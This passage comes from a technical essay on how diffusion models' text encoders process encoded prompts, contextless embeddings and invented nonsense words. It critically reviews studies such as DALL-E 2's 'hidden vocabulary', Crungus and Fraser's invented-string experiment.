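| Digit for a letter | c4t | c, 4, t | Yes | No |
| ROT13 | png | png | Yes | No |
| Base16 | 636174 | 6, 3, 6, 1, 7, 4 | Yes | No |
| Base32 | MNQXI=== | mnqxi, === | No | No |
| Base64 | Y2F0 | y, 2, f, 0 | No | Yes |

If CLIP failed on Base64 only because of the lost capitals, it should succeed on Base32. If the shifting spelling were the only other obstacle, CLIP should at least succeed on Base16. Failure on all three would suggest a more basic cause, such as CLIP never having learned to connect codes with words.

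CLIP's tokenizer decodes one kind of encoded text. In a web page, a character can be written as a number, so "c&#97;t" appears in a browser as "cat". Zilliz's copy of the tokenizer runs this conversion twice before it lower-cases and splits the text, so the encoder receives the usual token for "cat". A correct picture would therefore come from a rule a programmer wrote, which other versions of the tokenizer may lack. Without checking for such steps, someone testing coded prompts could credit the network with decoding that the tokenizer did.

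### The cost of length

Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, but the number of tokens usually grows by more than a third. "Cat" goes from one token to four because the digits in "y2f0" separate the letters. Runs of letters such as "ysbjyxq" are also likely to split into several tokens, because the tokenizer's merges were learned from ordinary text.

CLIP has 75 positions for the prompt after the start and end markers, enough for 75 words of plain English if every word were one token. In the worst case, Base64 takes one token per character, so the prompt would fit only 18 complete groups of four, which encode 54 characters, or about ten words. Actual Base64 does somewhat better when the tokenizer can merge pairs of letters. Base16 doubles the length of the text and its digits never merge, so a long description can run out of space even sooner.

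Software differs in how it handles prompts that exceed the limit. OpenAI's function stops with an error unless the user asks for truncation. Calvin University's notebook turns truncation on, so the end of the prompt is dropped without warning. That part never reaches the encoder, and no search can recover it. The beginning of a Base64 message remains decodable because each group of characters can be decoded independently.

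Some programs avoid truncating long prompts. A popular interface for Stable Diffusion, whose source files include *sd_hijack_clip.py*, splits a long prompt into chunks of 75 prompt tokens. CLIP encodes each chunk separately, and the image network receives all the resulting vectors. If the coded form of a word is split between two chunks, no position in the encoder has access to all of it.

### Present, extractable and rewarded

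An encoder can decode a message only if the tokens still contain the information, the network can perform the computation needed to extract it, and training rewarded that computation.

Short messages in ROT13 or Base64 meet the first condition. Josefsson warns that Base64 hides text from view but offers no real secrecy, since anyone can reverse it. That doesn't mean that CLIP can read it, just as a photograph of a page contains all of the page's text but a network that has never learned to read can't use it.

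The computation is considerably harder for Base64 than for ROT13. To decode "y2f0" or a longer string, CLIP's text encoder would have to:

1. Recover the characters inside each token, which the token's number does not show.
2. Find where each group of four characters begins.
3. Choose between capital and small letters.
4. Convert the characters to bits and regroup these into letters.
5. Assemble the letters into words, and produce vectors similar to those for the plain words.

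The CLIP text encoder described by Radford and colleagues has 12 layers and processes a prompt in a single pass. It cannot output an intermediate result and build on it, as a language model can when it decodes a message piece by piece in its answer. Each position in the encoder also depends only on the text up to that point, so the meaning of a coded word could appear only near the end of its code or later.

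This makes general Base64 decoding in CLIP unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because the number of layers isn't enough to tell exactly which strings a transformer can handle. The argument is weaker for ROT13, which always spells a given word the same way. A network could learn "qbt" as another word for a dog, as it learns foreign words, without knowing anything about the alphabet. Twelve layers should be enough to memorize at least the common words this way, but the network would still fail on words it hadn't learned, so it wouldn't be decoding the cipher in general.

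CLIP's training gives a stronger reason for doubt, because web captions seldom contain ciphers. If one caption in a million had been in ROT13, CLIP's 400 million training pairs would have included 400 such captions. These would have been spread over hundreds or thousands of different words, so "qbt" ("dog") would hardly ever have appeared beside a dog. The true number was probably lower, because the pairs were collected with search queries that were mostly ordinary English words. A caption entirely in code would match a query only if a coded word happened to be a query too, as "terra" ("green") or "pyrex" ("clerk") might.

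Training may even have taught the encoder to largely ignore Base64. File names and product numbers in web captions often look like random letters and digits, and many are unrelated to the picture. An encoder matches captions to images more reliably if such strings have little influence on its pooled embedding. It could also have learned to recognise coded text, since base encodings leave a characteristic statistical pattern, as Josefsson notes. If a Base64 prompt produced a picture of a computer screen full of characters, the encoder would have recognised the type of text without decoding the message.

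### Altered spellings that captions contain

The argument about reward also suggests that an encoder can learn some altered words. People who post pictures write "doggo" for a dog, stretch words for emphasis, and add hashtags and emoji. Forms that are common in captions may be familiar to the encoder even if a dictionary would count them as misspelled.

An experiment from before CLIP suggests that this kind of text carries useful information. Radford and colleagues describe how researchers trained an image network to predict which words appeared in the titles, descriptions and hashtags of photographs in a large public collection. The network transferred to other tasks about as well as one trained on ImageNet's carefully labelled pictures. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not separate hashtags from titles or test unusual spellings.

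Hashtags and emoji would reach the encoder in different ways. The tokenizer separates the "#" in "#cat" from the letters, so the normal token for "cat" survives. The tag "#catsofinstagram" has no spaces, so its effect depends on how the tokenizer's merges split it and how often it appeared in training captions. A cat emoji shares no letters with "cat", so it can produce a cat only if the encoder has learned the symbol separately.

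A familiar string can work without resembling the original word, while an unfamiliar one may fail even if most of its letters are unchanged. If this account is right, common slang and emoji should work better than rare misspellings that change fewer characters. Success with a typo should depend more on the resulting tokens than on the number of wrong letters, and ROT13 should work, if at all, for isolated words. The account would be wrong if an image model with a CLIP encoder drew the right subject for many new ROT13 sentences, with no step that rewrote the prompts first.

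## Experiments that strip information from the embeddings

Given the prompt "a red cube", a text encoder can join "cu" and "be" into the meaning of "cube" and relate the cube to the word "red", which a table of tokens cannot do. If the image network needs only one of these abilities, an unusual prompt should do the most harm when it interferes with that one. Spingarn and colleagues removed information from the vectors that three image models receive, then checked whether the pictures got worse.

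### Vectors without context

One experiment stripped the context from "red" by running other captions that contain the token through the text encoder and averaging their vectors at "red". Averaging keeps what the captions have in common and largely cancels details specific to one caption, such as a bus or a dress. The average then replaced the original vector, and vectors from an empty prompt filled the unused positions. The image network was unchanged.

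The method has three versions, which differ in the captions that go into the average.

| Version | Captions averaged for "cu" in "a red cube" | Separates "housework" from "workhouse"? | Separates "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of tokens | Any that contain the token "cu" | No | No |
| Bag of words | Those in which "cu" is part of "cube" | Yes | No |
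| Bag of position-tagged words | Those in which "cu" is part of "cube" and is the third token | Yes | Yes |

"Housework" and "workhouse" both split into "house" and "work", so a bag of tokens represents household chores and a Victorian poorhouse with the same two vectors. In a bag of words, the vector for "house" differs between the two words.

Position tagging works because each token's vector contains information about the token's position. Spingarn and colleagues checked this with 230,000 tokens from captions. They compared each token's vector with that token's average vectors at different positions and picked the position with the closest average. This gave the exact position for most tokens in all three encoders they tested.

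All three versions still need a text encoder. Even the position-tagged words keep the result of combining each word's tokens and lack only information about the other words in the prompt.

### How often the pictures were no worse

The tests covered Stable Diffusion 3 and fast versions of FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, all diffusion transformers. The prompts came from DrawBench, GenEval and MS-COCO. GenEval has short prompts that test things like counting, colours and positions, and MS-COCO has everyday captions. For each prompt, Gemma 3, a Google model that processes text and images, compared a picture made from the full embeddings with one made from contextless vectors. It first judged whether either picture fitted the prompt significantly better and, if so, then chose which.

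The non-inferiority rate is the share of comparisons that the contextless picture won or tied. On MS-COCO captions, the pictures Stable Diffusion 3 made from position-tagged words won 22.3% of comparisons and tied 48.2%, for a rate of 70.5%. Pictures made from the full embeddings won the other 29.5%, for a baseline rate of 77.7%. Because ties count for both sides, two equally good methods with this many ties would each score about 74%, so a rate below 100% does not in itself indicate failure.

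In most settings, position-tagged words reached about 65%, while the full embeddings reached 70% to 90%. The table gives the rates in percent, and its last column shows the full embeddings' rate against position-tagged words.

| Model and prompts | Bag of tokens | Bag of words | Position-tagged words | Full embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, DrawBench | 42 | 59 | 63 | 72 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, GenEval | 44 | 69 | 69 | 74 |
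| Stable Diffusion 3, MS-COCO | 46 | 50 | 71 | 78 |
| FLUX.1, DrawBench | 39 | 41 | 56 | 79 |
| FLUX.1, GenEval | 53 | 59 | 74 | 82 |
| FLUX.1, MS-COCO | 55 | 57 | 65 | 82 |
| FLUX.2, DrawBench | 31 | 41 | 54 | 85 |
| FLUX.2, GenEval | 33 | 44 | 67 | 97 |
| FLUX.2, MS-COCO | 43 | 57 | 67 | 91 |

Across the nine settings, the averages are 43% for tokens, 53% for words, 65% for position-tagged words and 82% for the full embeddings. Joining tokens into words adds about ten points, and adding position about twelve more. Spingarn and colleagues describe position-tagged words as on par with the full embeddings. That is somewhat generous, because on average the full embeddings won about 35% of comparisons against them and lost about 18%.

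Human judges saw a smaller difference. In a study with 25 people and 30 prompts from DrawBench, neither picture had a significant advantage on 63% of the prompts. People preferred the picture made from the full embeddings on 20% and the one made from position-tagged words on 16%. On 30 GenEval prompts, the figures were 60%, 25% and 14%.

The models differ on GenEval's own scoring, which checks pictures for the requested objects and attributes. Removing context hardly changed the overall score for FLUX.1 (70.4 to 70.7) and lowered it slightly for Stable Diffusion 3 (66.0 to 63.9). FLUX.2's score fell from 82.3 to 71.3 overall, and from 92.7 to 58.9 on prompts that name two objects. FLUX.2, which uses Qwen3 as its encoder, may have learned to rely on the richer context, or averaging may damage Qwen3's vectors more than T5's.

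Results also depend on the content of the prompt. The rates were 88% to 100% for a single object, but for written text in the picture they were only 27% with Stable Diffusion 3, 37% with FLUX.1 and 24% with FLUX.2. Spingarn and colleagues connect the lower rates to quotation marks, which change the vector of the word inside them. In a prompt for a sign that reads "cat", the quotation marks indicate that the model should draw the letters and not the animal, and an average over ordinary captions loses that instruction.

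Long, detailed prompts were also harder, with rates of 41.5% to 57% for position-tagged words, 14% to 19% for the bag of words, and 7% to 11% for the bag of tokens. When a prompt contains more objects and attributes, they can be combined wrongly in more ways if their order is missing.

### Where a word's meaning sits

*Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) shows why vectors without context can do so well. The researchers encoded a whole prompt, kept the vectors of one token and replaced all others with padding vectors, so that the picture would show what the image network gets from that token alone. They did this for 3,891 words and fixed expressions from 1,053 prompts, mainly with FLUX.1 and its T5 encoder, and had a vision-language model check the pictures.

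For 89% of these words and expressions, at least one token was enough on its own to produce the whole concept. "Pelican" splits into "pe", "lic" and "an", and the vector at "lic" alone produced a pelican, while those at "pe" and "an" did not. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" was enough to produce the bridge. Even long expressions usually had only one or two such tokens.

The vector for "lic" represents a pelican only because T5 has combined it with the pieces on either side, which makes those other pieces largely redundant. When Kaplan and colleagues removed such redundant pieces from 339 prompts, the share of pictures that failed to match the prompt fell from 16.5% to 13%.

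In encoders where each position depends only on earlier ones, such as CLIP, a word's meaning tends to be concentrated in its last token. The experiments found no good rule for predicting which token carries the meaning in T5. A token's resemblance to the full word and how often the two occur together were only moderate or weak predictors, and in "T-shirt" the "T" could be enough to convey the meaning.

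T5 mixes different words much less than it mixes the pieces of one word. In "a green dog", the vector at "dog" carried no visual information about green. Kaplan and colleagues found that one word or expression picked up visible content from the other in only 11% of 15,950 pairs. So for most words in a prompt, averaging has little context to remove.

Context can even give a word the wrong meaning. In "a pool by a table", the vector at "pool" comes to represent a pool table. One test used 110 prompts chosen because FLUX models made this kind of error. Replacing the affected word's vectors with ones encoded without the misleading context cut the error rate from 94% to 14% in the fast version of FLUX.1. Such errors may partly explain why the pictures that Spingarn and colleagues made without context sometimes won.

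An object can be missing from the picture even when the encoder has captured the word's meaning. Kaplan and colleagues took words that FLUX.1 had left out of its pictures and used T5's own text decoder to turn the words' vectors into descriptions. 67% of the descriptions were accurate. For example, the decoder identified a tuba as a musical instrument, although the image network had not drawn one.

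### How meaning builds up inside the encoder

In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) traced how an encoder arrives at these vectors. They took the vectors from every fourth layer, skipped the remaining layers, rescaled the vectors with the encoder's final normalisation step, and had the image network generate an image from each result. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP-type encoder, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5.

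In DeepFloyd, simple descriptions produced correct pictures at earlier layers than complex ones. A cow was complete by layer 8 of 24, a yellow dolphin appeared at layer 16, and "a pink snail and an orange donut" came out right only at layer 24. Pictures from early layers often showed the right things in the wrong relation. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud.

Common animals such as the kangaroo also appeared earlier, some by layer 8, while less common ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only in the upper layers. With T5, images from successive layers showed first a generic animal, then a mammal, then the species. With CLIP, the first meaningful image was usually already close to the final animal.

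Toker and colleagues attribute the delay to how rarely such animals occur in the training data. The tokenizer may also contribute, because it tends to split rare names into more pieces, which the encoder has to join before it can retrieve anything about the animal. The experiment does not separate these causes.

When the final layer produced a wrong picture for a simple prompt with a colour or a relation, an earlier layer had produced a correct one about 80% of the time, so the encoder had the right content and then lost it. For uncommon animals, earlier layers had usually failed too, probably because the encoder had never learned the animal's name.

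### The collapse of older U-Nets

Spingarn and colleagues also gave position-tagged words to two older models with U-Nets and CLIP-type encoders, and both failed almost completely. On DrawBench, the non-inferiority rate was 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for SDXL. The researchers conclude that diffusion transformers can interpret language themselves, while U-Nets depend on the text encoder to do it.

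The failed pictures don't fit this explanation well. A model that has information about the words but not their relations should draw the right objects in the wrong arrangement. Stable Diffusion 2.1 did this when Toker and colleagues gave it vectors from early layers. When given position-tagged words, the same model produced pictures that had nothing to do with the prompts and looked as if they all came from a similar source.

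The U-Nets also had little grammatical information to lose. Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu, in *Text Embedding is Not All You Need*, examined the CLIP vectors that Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives for prompts like "a black car and a white clock". The vectors of an adjective and its noun were no more similar than those of two unrelated nouns. Similarity is a crude measure and could miss relations stored in another form, but this result gives no reason to expect a total collapse when the context is removed.

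Perhaps a U-Net can't use averaged vectors because it wasn't trained on any. Averages also differ from ordinary vectors in length. For example, two vectors of length one at right angles have an average of length 0.71. Length may matter, since Toker and colleagues found the final normalisation step crucial for coherent pictures, and Spingarn and colleagues averaged the encoder's output after that step.

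However, Toker and colleagues also showed that Stable Diffusion 2.1 can use some vectors that were absent from its training, as long as they are normalised. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore not enough to explain the failure. For ten prompts with FLUX.1, Spingarn and colleagues varied the number of captions in each average and saw no change in the content of the pictures. The role of averaging could be tested directly in SDXL by using only one caption, so that the vector is an actual encoder output. If SDXL still failed, averaging would not be the cause.

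A more specific explanation is that older models rely heavily on CLIP's end marker and its summary of the prompt. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) swapped the end markers of 3,000 pairs of prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The pictures mostly matched the prompt that supplied the end markers rather than the one that supplied the words. Given the words "a brown chair" and the end markers of "a blue bird", the model drew a bird but kept some of the brown.

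Part of this effect comes from repetition. According to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), early Stable Diffusion pads the prompt with copies of the end marker, while version 2.1 uses a neutral token. But in a fast version of SDXL, Kaplan and colleagues found that pictures generated from just a single end marker matched the prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the full prompt. In the same model, 55% of words and expressions had no token that could produce them on its own, compared with 11% in FLUX.1.

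In the contextless versions, the end marker's vector is either an average over unrelated captions or taken from an empty prompt, so it contains no information about the actual prompt. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 therefore lose their best source of information and have to rely on word vectors that were already weak. The three transformers also receive vectors from T5 or Qwen3, in which individual words carry more of the meaning.

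Yi and colleagues also found that the uninformative start marker received, on average, more than 90% of the attention weight in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The words and end markers therefore steer the image through the remaining less than 10%.

### Transformers and U-Nets with the same encoder

Spingarn and colleagues trained a small transformer and a small U-Net with the same T5 encoder to rule out the encoder as the cause. Each model had 30 million parameters and was trained on 10,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, with captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square". With position-tagged words, the non-inferiority rate was 67.56% for the transformer and 26.27% for the U-Net.

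CLIP's end marker can't explain this difference, so the type of image network seems to matter. The U-Net's 26.27% is also well above the 4% for SDXL. The two figures come from very different tests, but they are consistent with CLIP having caused part of the earlier collapse. The experiment doesn't show whether the U-Net is worse at working out relations between words or just more sensitive to vectors it didn't see in training. Training a new U-Net on contextless vectors would distinguish between these explanations.

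Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*. They trained small transformers to draw two shapes in a given arrangement, such as a red square above a blue circle. Some models received T5's vectors. Others received a fixed random vector for each token, plus a code for its position, so these models had to get all information about relations from word order.

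The models learned the task with both random vectors and T5. For captions in the training format, the largest model placed the shapes correctly in 84% of pictures with random vectors and 81% with T5. Without the position code, accuracy with random vectors dropped to 21%. The text vectors stayed fixed while the picture formed, as they do in older U-Nets. A transformer can therefore learn to interpret simple relations by itself, even from vectors that contain no information about language.

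In the models trained with T5, however, hiding the relation word from the image network barely affected the result, because T5 had already copied the relation into the vectors of the shape words. Hiding the second shape word lowered accuracy on relations by 50%. These models were also fragile. Adding "the" before the second shape word reduced correct placements from 81% to 50%, while the model with random vectors was unaffected.

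This limits what the contextless experiments can establish. A good picture made without context shows that the image network can work without it, but the network may still use context when it is available. Wang and colleagues found that a transformer may depend on the encoder for relations it could have learned to work out alone. However, their models were tiny and trained on very uniform captions, and large models trained on varied text may be less fragile.

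Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 could also rebuild lost context, because their image networks update the text vectors during generation. *Padding Tone* (2025) reports evidence that FLUX.1 does this. When the padding after a prompt left the text encoder, it held almost no information about the prompt. But when the experimenters let the image network use only the padding vectors, as updated during generation, the pictures still matched the prompt better than chance. They scored 0.22 on a measure of match to the prompt, compared with 0.10 for empty padding and 0.33 for the normal process. The image network had therefore added information about the prompt to the padding.

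Spingarn and colleagues observed a related process with position-tagged words. For "a photo of a green backpack left to a yellow suitcase", FLUX.1's attention for "green" first spread over the whole image and later settled on the backpack, although the vector for "green" contained nothing about backpacks. So the image networks in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 plausibly work out much of the sentence structure. The collapse of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL is weak evidence that U-Nets can't.

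### Joining fragments of an unfamiliar string

Joining fragments into words is the part of a text encoder's work that the image network has the most difficulty replacing. A transformer can recover much of a sentence's structure from the meanings and order of its words, but only if the fragments have already been joined into words. In a further test, Spingarn and colleagues preserved each token's position but did not join tokens into words. The image network received the pieces of "cube" in the right order, so it could in principle have joined them itself. The non-inferiority rate was about 50% in most settings, compared with about 65% with joined words. This gap understates the effect of joining, because most words in ordinary captions are single tokens.

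An unfamiliar string probably disrupts this step. T5 can represent a pelican at the token "lic" because its training text included "pe", "lic" and "an" together in passages about pelicans. It has had no comparable training on the pieces of a new nonsense word, a rare misspelling or a line of Base64. The image network then receives the encoder's output for a combination the encoder never learned, and the image network's ability to interpret word order doesn't help. This is an inference from results on ordinary words, since neither Kaplan and colleagues nor Spingarn and colleagues included misspellings or rare words.

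This fits the expectation that the tokens a typo produces matter more than how many letters are wrong. The vectors at "pe" and "an" did not produce a pelican even when the word was spelled correctly, so there is little reason to expect them to do so when it is misspelled.

In a model that gets its word vectors from T5, a strange word should also mostly affect only its own part of the picture. Given "a snudgeoid beside a red cube", FLUX.1 should still draw the cube, because words seldom pick up visible content from each other. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the strange word could affect the cube too, because it also enters the end marker's summary, on which the whole picture depends.

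## Experiments with nonsense words

### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

In 2022, DALL-E 2 could draw convincing scenes but not legible writing. When a prompt asked for subtitles, the picture usually contained strings that looked like words but meant nothing. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, copied such strings from the pictures and used them as prompts.

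Their best-known example began with the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles". They transcribed two pieces of gibberish from the picture and used them as prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They repeated the procedure and got a longer phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced bugs or other pests in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest.

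When Daras and Dimakis joined the bird phrase and the bug phrase with "eating", some images showed birds eating bugs. When they asked for the bird phrase in different artistic styles, DALL-E 2 sometimes drew flying insects, so the phrase seemed to mean something that flies rather than only a bird.

Daras and Dimakis suggested from these results that the gibberish was a vocabulary DALL-E 2 had developed internally. On this reading, the farmers were discussing birds that interfere with their vegetables. A picture of two whales talking about food contained text that they transcribed approximately as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea.", and using this as a prompt produced images of seafood. In a web summary, they shortened it to "Wa ch zod rea."

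Daras and Dimakis called their study preliminary. Some strings gave random images when typed back in as prompts, and finding one that worked reliably took a lot of experimentation. They had no access to DALL-E 2's inner workings, but conjectured that CLIP's text encoder gives "Apoploe vesrreaitais" a vector close to the one for "bird".

### Selected examples and loose matches

Critics objected that people had selected the examples. An article in The Conversation pointed out that few people could use DALL-E 2 at the time, and that the pictures in circulation were "cherry-picked" from many outputs. Selection alone could make gibberish look like a vocabulary. If one gibberish string in 20 produced a recurring subject by chance, a search through 60 strings would find about three. Daras and Dimakis don't report how many strings they tried, so we can't tell from their examples how common such strings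 are.

The criterion for matching a string to the original prompt was also loose. Two farmers might talk about vegetables, birds, bugs, tractors or rain, and nobody had decided beforehand which subjects would count as a match.

Bach (2022) accepted that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds but called its connection to the text DALL-E 2 draws in images spurious. In his account, DALL-E 2 combines letter shapes but can't spell, so the same request yields different "secret words" every time. A random string can still map to a region of the embedding space that corresponds to a consistent subject. The string would then produce birds no matter where it came from, and its appearance in a picture of farmers would be a coincidence.

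Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* reports a related objection by the researcher Benjamin Hilton, who found that adding "3D render" to a prompt associated with bugs gave sea creatures and rocks. With an ordinary noun, the images would normally show the same subject in the new style. Hilton's best guess was random chance, although he conceded that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" might look like the Latin name of a bird or bug.

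A fair test of the vocabulary claim would take every string that DALL-E 2 draws for a fixed list of prompts and use each string as a new prompt. Judges who did not know which original prompt led to each new picture would try to match all the pictures, including apparent failures, to the original prompts. If the strings carried the meaning of the scenes they came from, the judges should do better than chance.

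### Opening tokens shared with bird names

Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offers a more specific explanation for the birds. CLIP's byte-pair encoding splits "Apoploe" into pieces. Some of these pieces also begin the scientific names of bird families, such as "apo" in Apodidae (swifts) and "plo" in Ploceidae (weavers).

Since later tokens can't affect earlier ones in CLIP's text encoder, "Apoploe" and "Apodidae" have identical vectors at a shared opening token. Captions with scientific names often accompany photographs of the animals, so the encoder may learn to associate pieces of bird names with birds. The end marker can then combine the associations of several pieces.

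The explanation is compatible with Daras and Dimakis's conjecture, because shared tokens could be why the phrase's vector lies near the one for "bird". Under this explanation, the phrase's general look also matters. Two unfamiliar words with Latin-looking endings resemble a species name, which might explain why the bug phrase mostly produced other animals when it didn't produce bugs.

Millière presents token overlap as a possible and perhaps partial cause. The piece "apo" also occurs in words unrelated to birds, such as "apoplexy", so it can hardly be enough on its own. One could test the explanation by keeping the shared tokens and changing the rest of the phrase, then changing the shared tokens and keeping the rest. If token overlap is the cause, the images should mostly still show birds after the first change but not after the second.

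Millière found that invented strings built from pieces of real words can evoke the concept behind those words. The model responds to the pieces it was trained on, so the effect can be explained without assuming that the model has a private language.

### Default pictures

An image generator draws something for every string, so a picture alone proves little. Some nonsense words produce consistent pictures, which needs an explanation, but these pictures rarely match a meaning that someone hid in the word. People debating DALL-E 2 often conflated these findings.

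A nonsense word can produce consistent images simply because the model returns similar images for many words it doesn't recognise. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) studied pictures that the commercial generator Midjourney returns for many unrelated prompts. "Pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, could produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. Midjourney produced much the same picture for other terms it apparently didn't recognise.

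Simonen and colleagues first found ten such default images by hand. They then analysed 757,728 images from 189,432 prompts by grouping similar images and looking for groups whose prompts had little in common. This search also found default images among the results of prompts written by ordinary users.

An experiment on nonsense words has to compare each word's pictures with those for other words, as well as with each other. Someone who typed only "pagpag" might get four pictures of similar women with clouds and wrongly conclude that the word had a fixed meaning in the model. They would notice the mistake only after trying other unfamiliar words.

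Simonen and colleagues also observed that familiar terms in a prompt tend to overshadow unfamiliar ones. A prompt such as "a snudgeoid on a beach" may consistently produce images of beaches, but this would reveal little about "snudgeoid".

### Crungus

The nonsense word "Crungus" became popular in 2022. According to IFLScience, the comedian Guy Kelly made it up and typed it into DALL-E mini, a freely available image generator. Repeated attempts produced pictures of a similar-looking monster, and people soon treated Crungus as a newly discovered cryptid, a rumoured creature like Bigfoot.

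Kelly enjoyed inventing words that evoke a feeling, such as "Plunff" and "Crudge", and he was trying names that "sound like a monster (to me, a human)". The picture loosely matched his intention. The word he used resembles "fungus" and "grungy", and a model that associates its fragments with such words could produce something similar.

However, Crungus is poor evidence about CLIP-based diffusion models. As Millière notes, DALL-E mini doesn't use diffusion, and its tokenizer may split words differently from CLIP's.

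### Fraser's test of 350 invented strings

Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out to find more words like Crungus and compare them with controls. The idea came from the linguistic concept of phonesthemes, which are groups of sounds that recur in words with related meanings, such as "gl" in "glow", "gleam" and "glitter". If CLIP has learned such patterns, words built from them should give more consistent pictures than random strings.

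Fraser built 200 words by joining an opening such as "cr" or "sn", a middle such as "ung" or "udge", and an ending such as "oid" or "us". The controls were 100 random but pronounceable strings, such as "diwoz", and 50 strings of consonants, such as "nkblq". The four comparison words were "crungus", "goblin", "fungus" and "mushroom". Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 16 pictures from each string, using the same 16 patterns of starting noise for every string, for a total of 5,664 pictures.

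To measure consistency, Fraser turned every picture into a vector with CLIP's image encoder and searched all the other pictures for its nearest neighbour. Purity@1 is the share of a string's 16 pictures whose nearest neighbour came from the same string:

$$\text{Purity@1}(S)=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{NN}(x_i)\in S\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the pictures for string $S$, and $\text{NN}(x_i)$ is its nearest neighbour. The bracket is one if the neighbour is also a picture for $S$ and zero otherwise. If neighbours were random, the expected score would be 15 in 5,663, or about 0.003.

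| Kind of string | Number | Mean Purity@1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from sound clusters | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 |
| Random, pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 |
| Consonants only | 50 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Comparison words | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 |

For the median word built from sound clusters, five of the 16 pictures had a neighbour from the same word, compared with only one for the median pronounceable control. The means differ by 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The groups still overlap a good deal. If the scores followed bell curves, a random word from the first group would score higher than a random control about 65% of the time.

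The measure rewards distinctive pictures as well as consistent ones. "Mushroom" was the only comparison word with a perfect score, and the other three averaged about 0.56. Pictures of goblins may be consistent and still score low because they resemble the creatures that other strings produce. Default images would also lower the scores, because the pictures for many strings would be neighbours of each other.

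A score near zero is therefore ambiguous. Fraser takes it to mean that a string's pictures scatter at random, but a string with little influence on the picture would also score near zero. Pictures that start from the same noise tend to share a layout, so the nearest neighbour of a weak string's picture would often be another weak string's picture from the same noise.

A high consistency score also doesn't show that a word has meaning. A word that always produced the same grey blur could score perfectly, as long as no other string produced it. The CLIP model used to compare the pictures is also the one whose text encoder steers Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its image encoder was trained to capture what captions mention, so it may separate pictures that look alike to people, or treat pictures that look different as similar. This doesn't readily explain the gap between the groups, since the same measure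 applies to all of them. Human judges or an unrelated image encoder would make the result more convincing, and Fraser agrees that human evaluation would help.

### Real words inside the invented ones

Seven of the 200 constructed words had a perfect score. Fraser checked these for existing meanings and excluded four. "Drudgea" recalls the Drudge Report, a news website, "skogum" contains the Swedish word for forest, and "groomus" contains "groom". "Crashor" contains "crash", so in Fraser's view the model was responding to a real word with an added ending.

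The three remaining words were "snudgeoid", which gave humanoid robots, "crashax", which gave dune buggies, and "broomix", which gave characters in the style of French and Belgian comics. Fraser concludes that the model made these pictures from sound patterns alone. But "crashax" and "broomix" contain "crash" and "broom", just as "crashor" and "groomus" contain "crash" and "groom". The rule that excluded "crashor" would exclude them too, leaving only "snudgeoid". Its ending comes from words such as "android" and "humanoid", which could account for the robots.

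The problem also affects the averages, because Fraser checked only the strings with perfect scores. About a quarter of the 100 possible combinations of opening and middle are English words, including "sloth", "skunk", "broth" and "sludge". A dictionary check removed a string only if the whole string was a word, so any of these could enter the experiment with an ending attached. Five of the seven strings with perfect scores contain such a word: "crash" twice, "broom", "groom" and "drudge".

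The groups also differ in length. The constructed words have five to nine letters, while the patterns for the pronounceable controls allow only three to five. Longer strings have more room for recognisable fragments and usually fill more token positions. Fraser's result supports a connection between familiar pieces of words and consistent pictures, but it can't separate the effect of sound clusters from the effects of complete words or length. Controls of the same length and constructed words that contain no real word would separate these causes.

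Purity@1 is also a poor measure of how a particular sound cluster affects the pictures. Fraser suggests that "ix" may be the strongest cluster in the study because it evokes Asterix and similar comics, yet words ending in "ix" had the lowest average of any ending, 0.295. If "ix" made many words produce comic characters, those characters would be each other's neighbours and lower the scores. Testing the claim would require measuring whether words with the same ending produce similar pictures.

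Three of the controls also got perfect scores. Two were pronounceable strings that turned out to be real words: "gopis" are milkmaids in Hindu tradition, and "coxen" occurs in the name of an Australian parrot. The third, "wtxmtb", was unpronounceable. Fraser plausibly attributes its score to a coincidence of tokens. The result shows that a string can produce consistent images without having a suggestive sound.

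Fraser also infers that pronounceability alone has no effect, because the two control groups did not differ significantly. With only 50 consonant strings, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

### Sharp and round words

Psychologists have long known that people tend to match "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a round one. Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, tested whether CLIP and Stable Diffusion make similar associations. Their invented words had a more uniform structure than Fraser's. Each had three syllables, with the first repeated at the end, as in "kitaki" and "bodubo". They used 324 words with letters that people associate with sharp shapes and 324 with letters that people associate with round ones.

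Alper and Averbuch-Elor defined a direction in CLIP's embedding space by adding up the vectors of ten adjectives such as "spiky" and subtracting those of ten adjectives such as "plump". A word's score is

$$\gamma=\hat v\cdot\hat w$$

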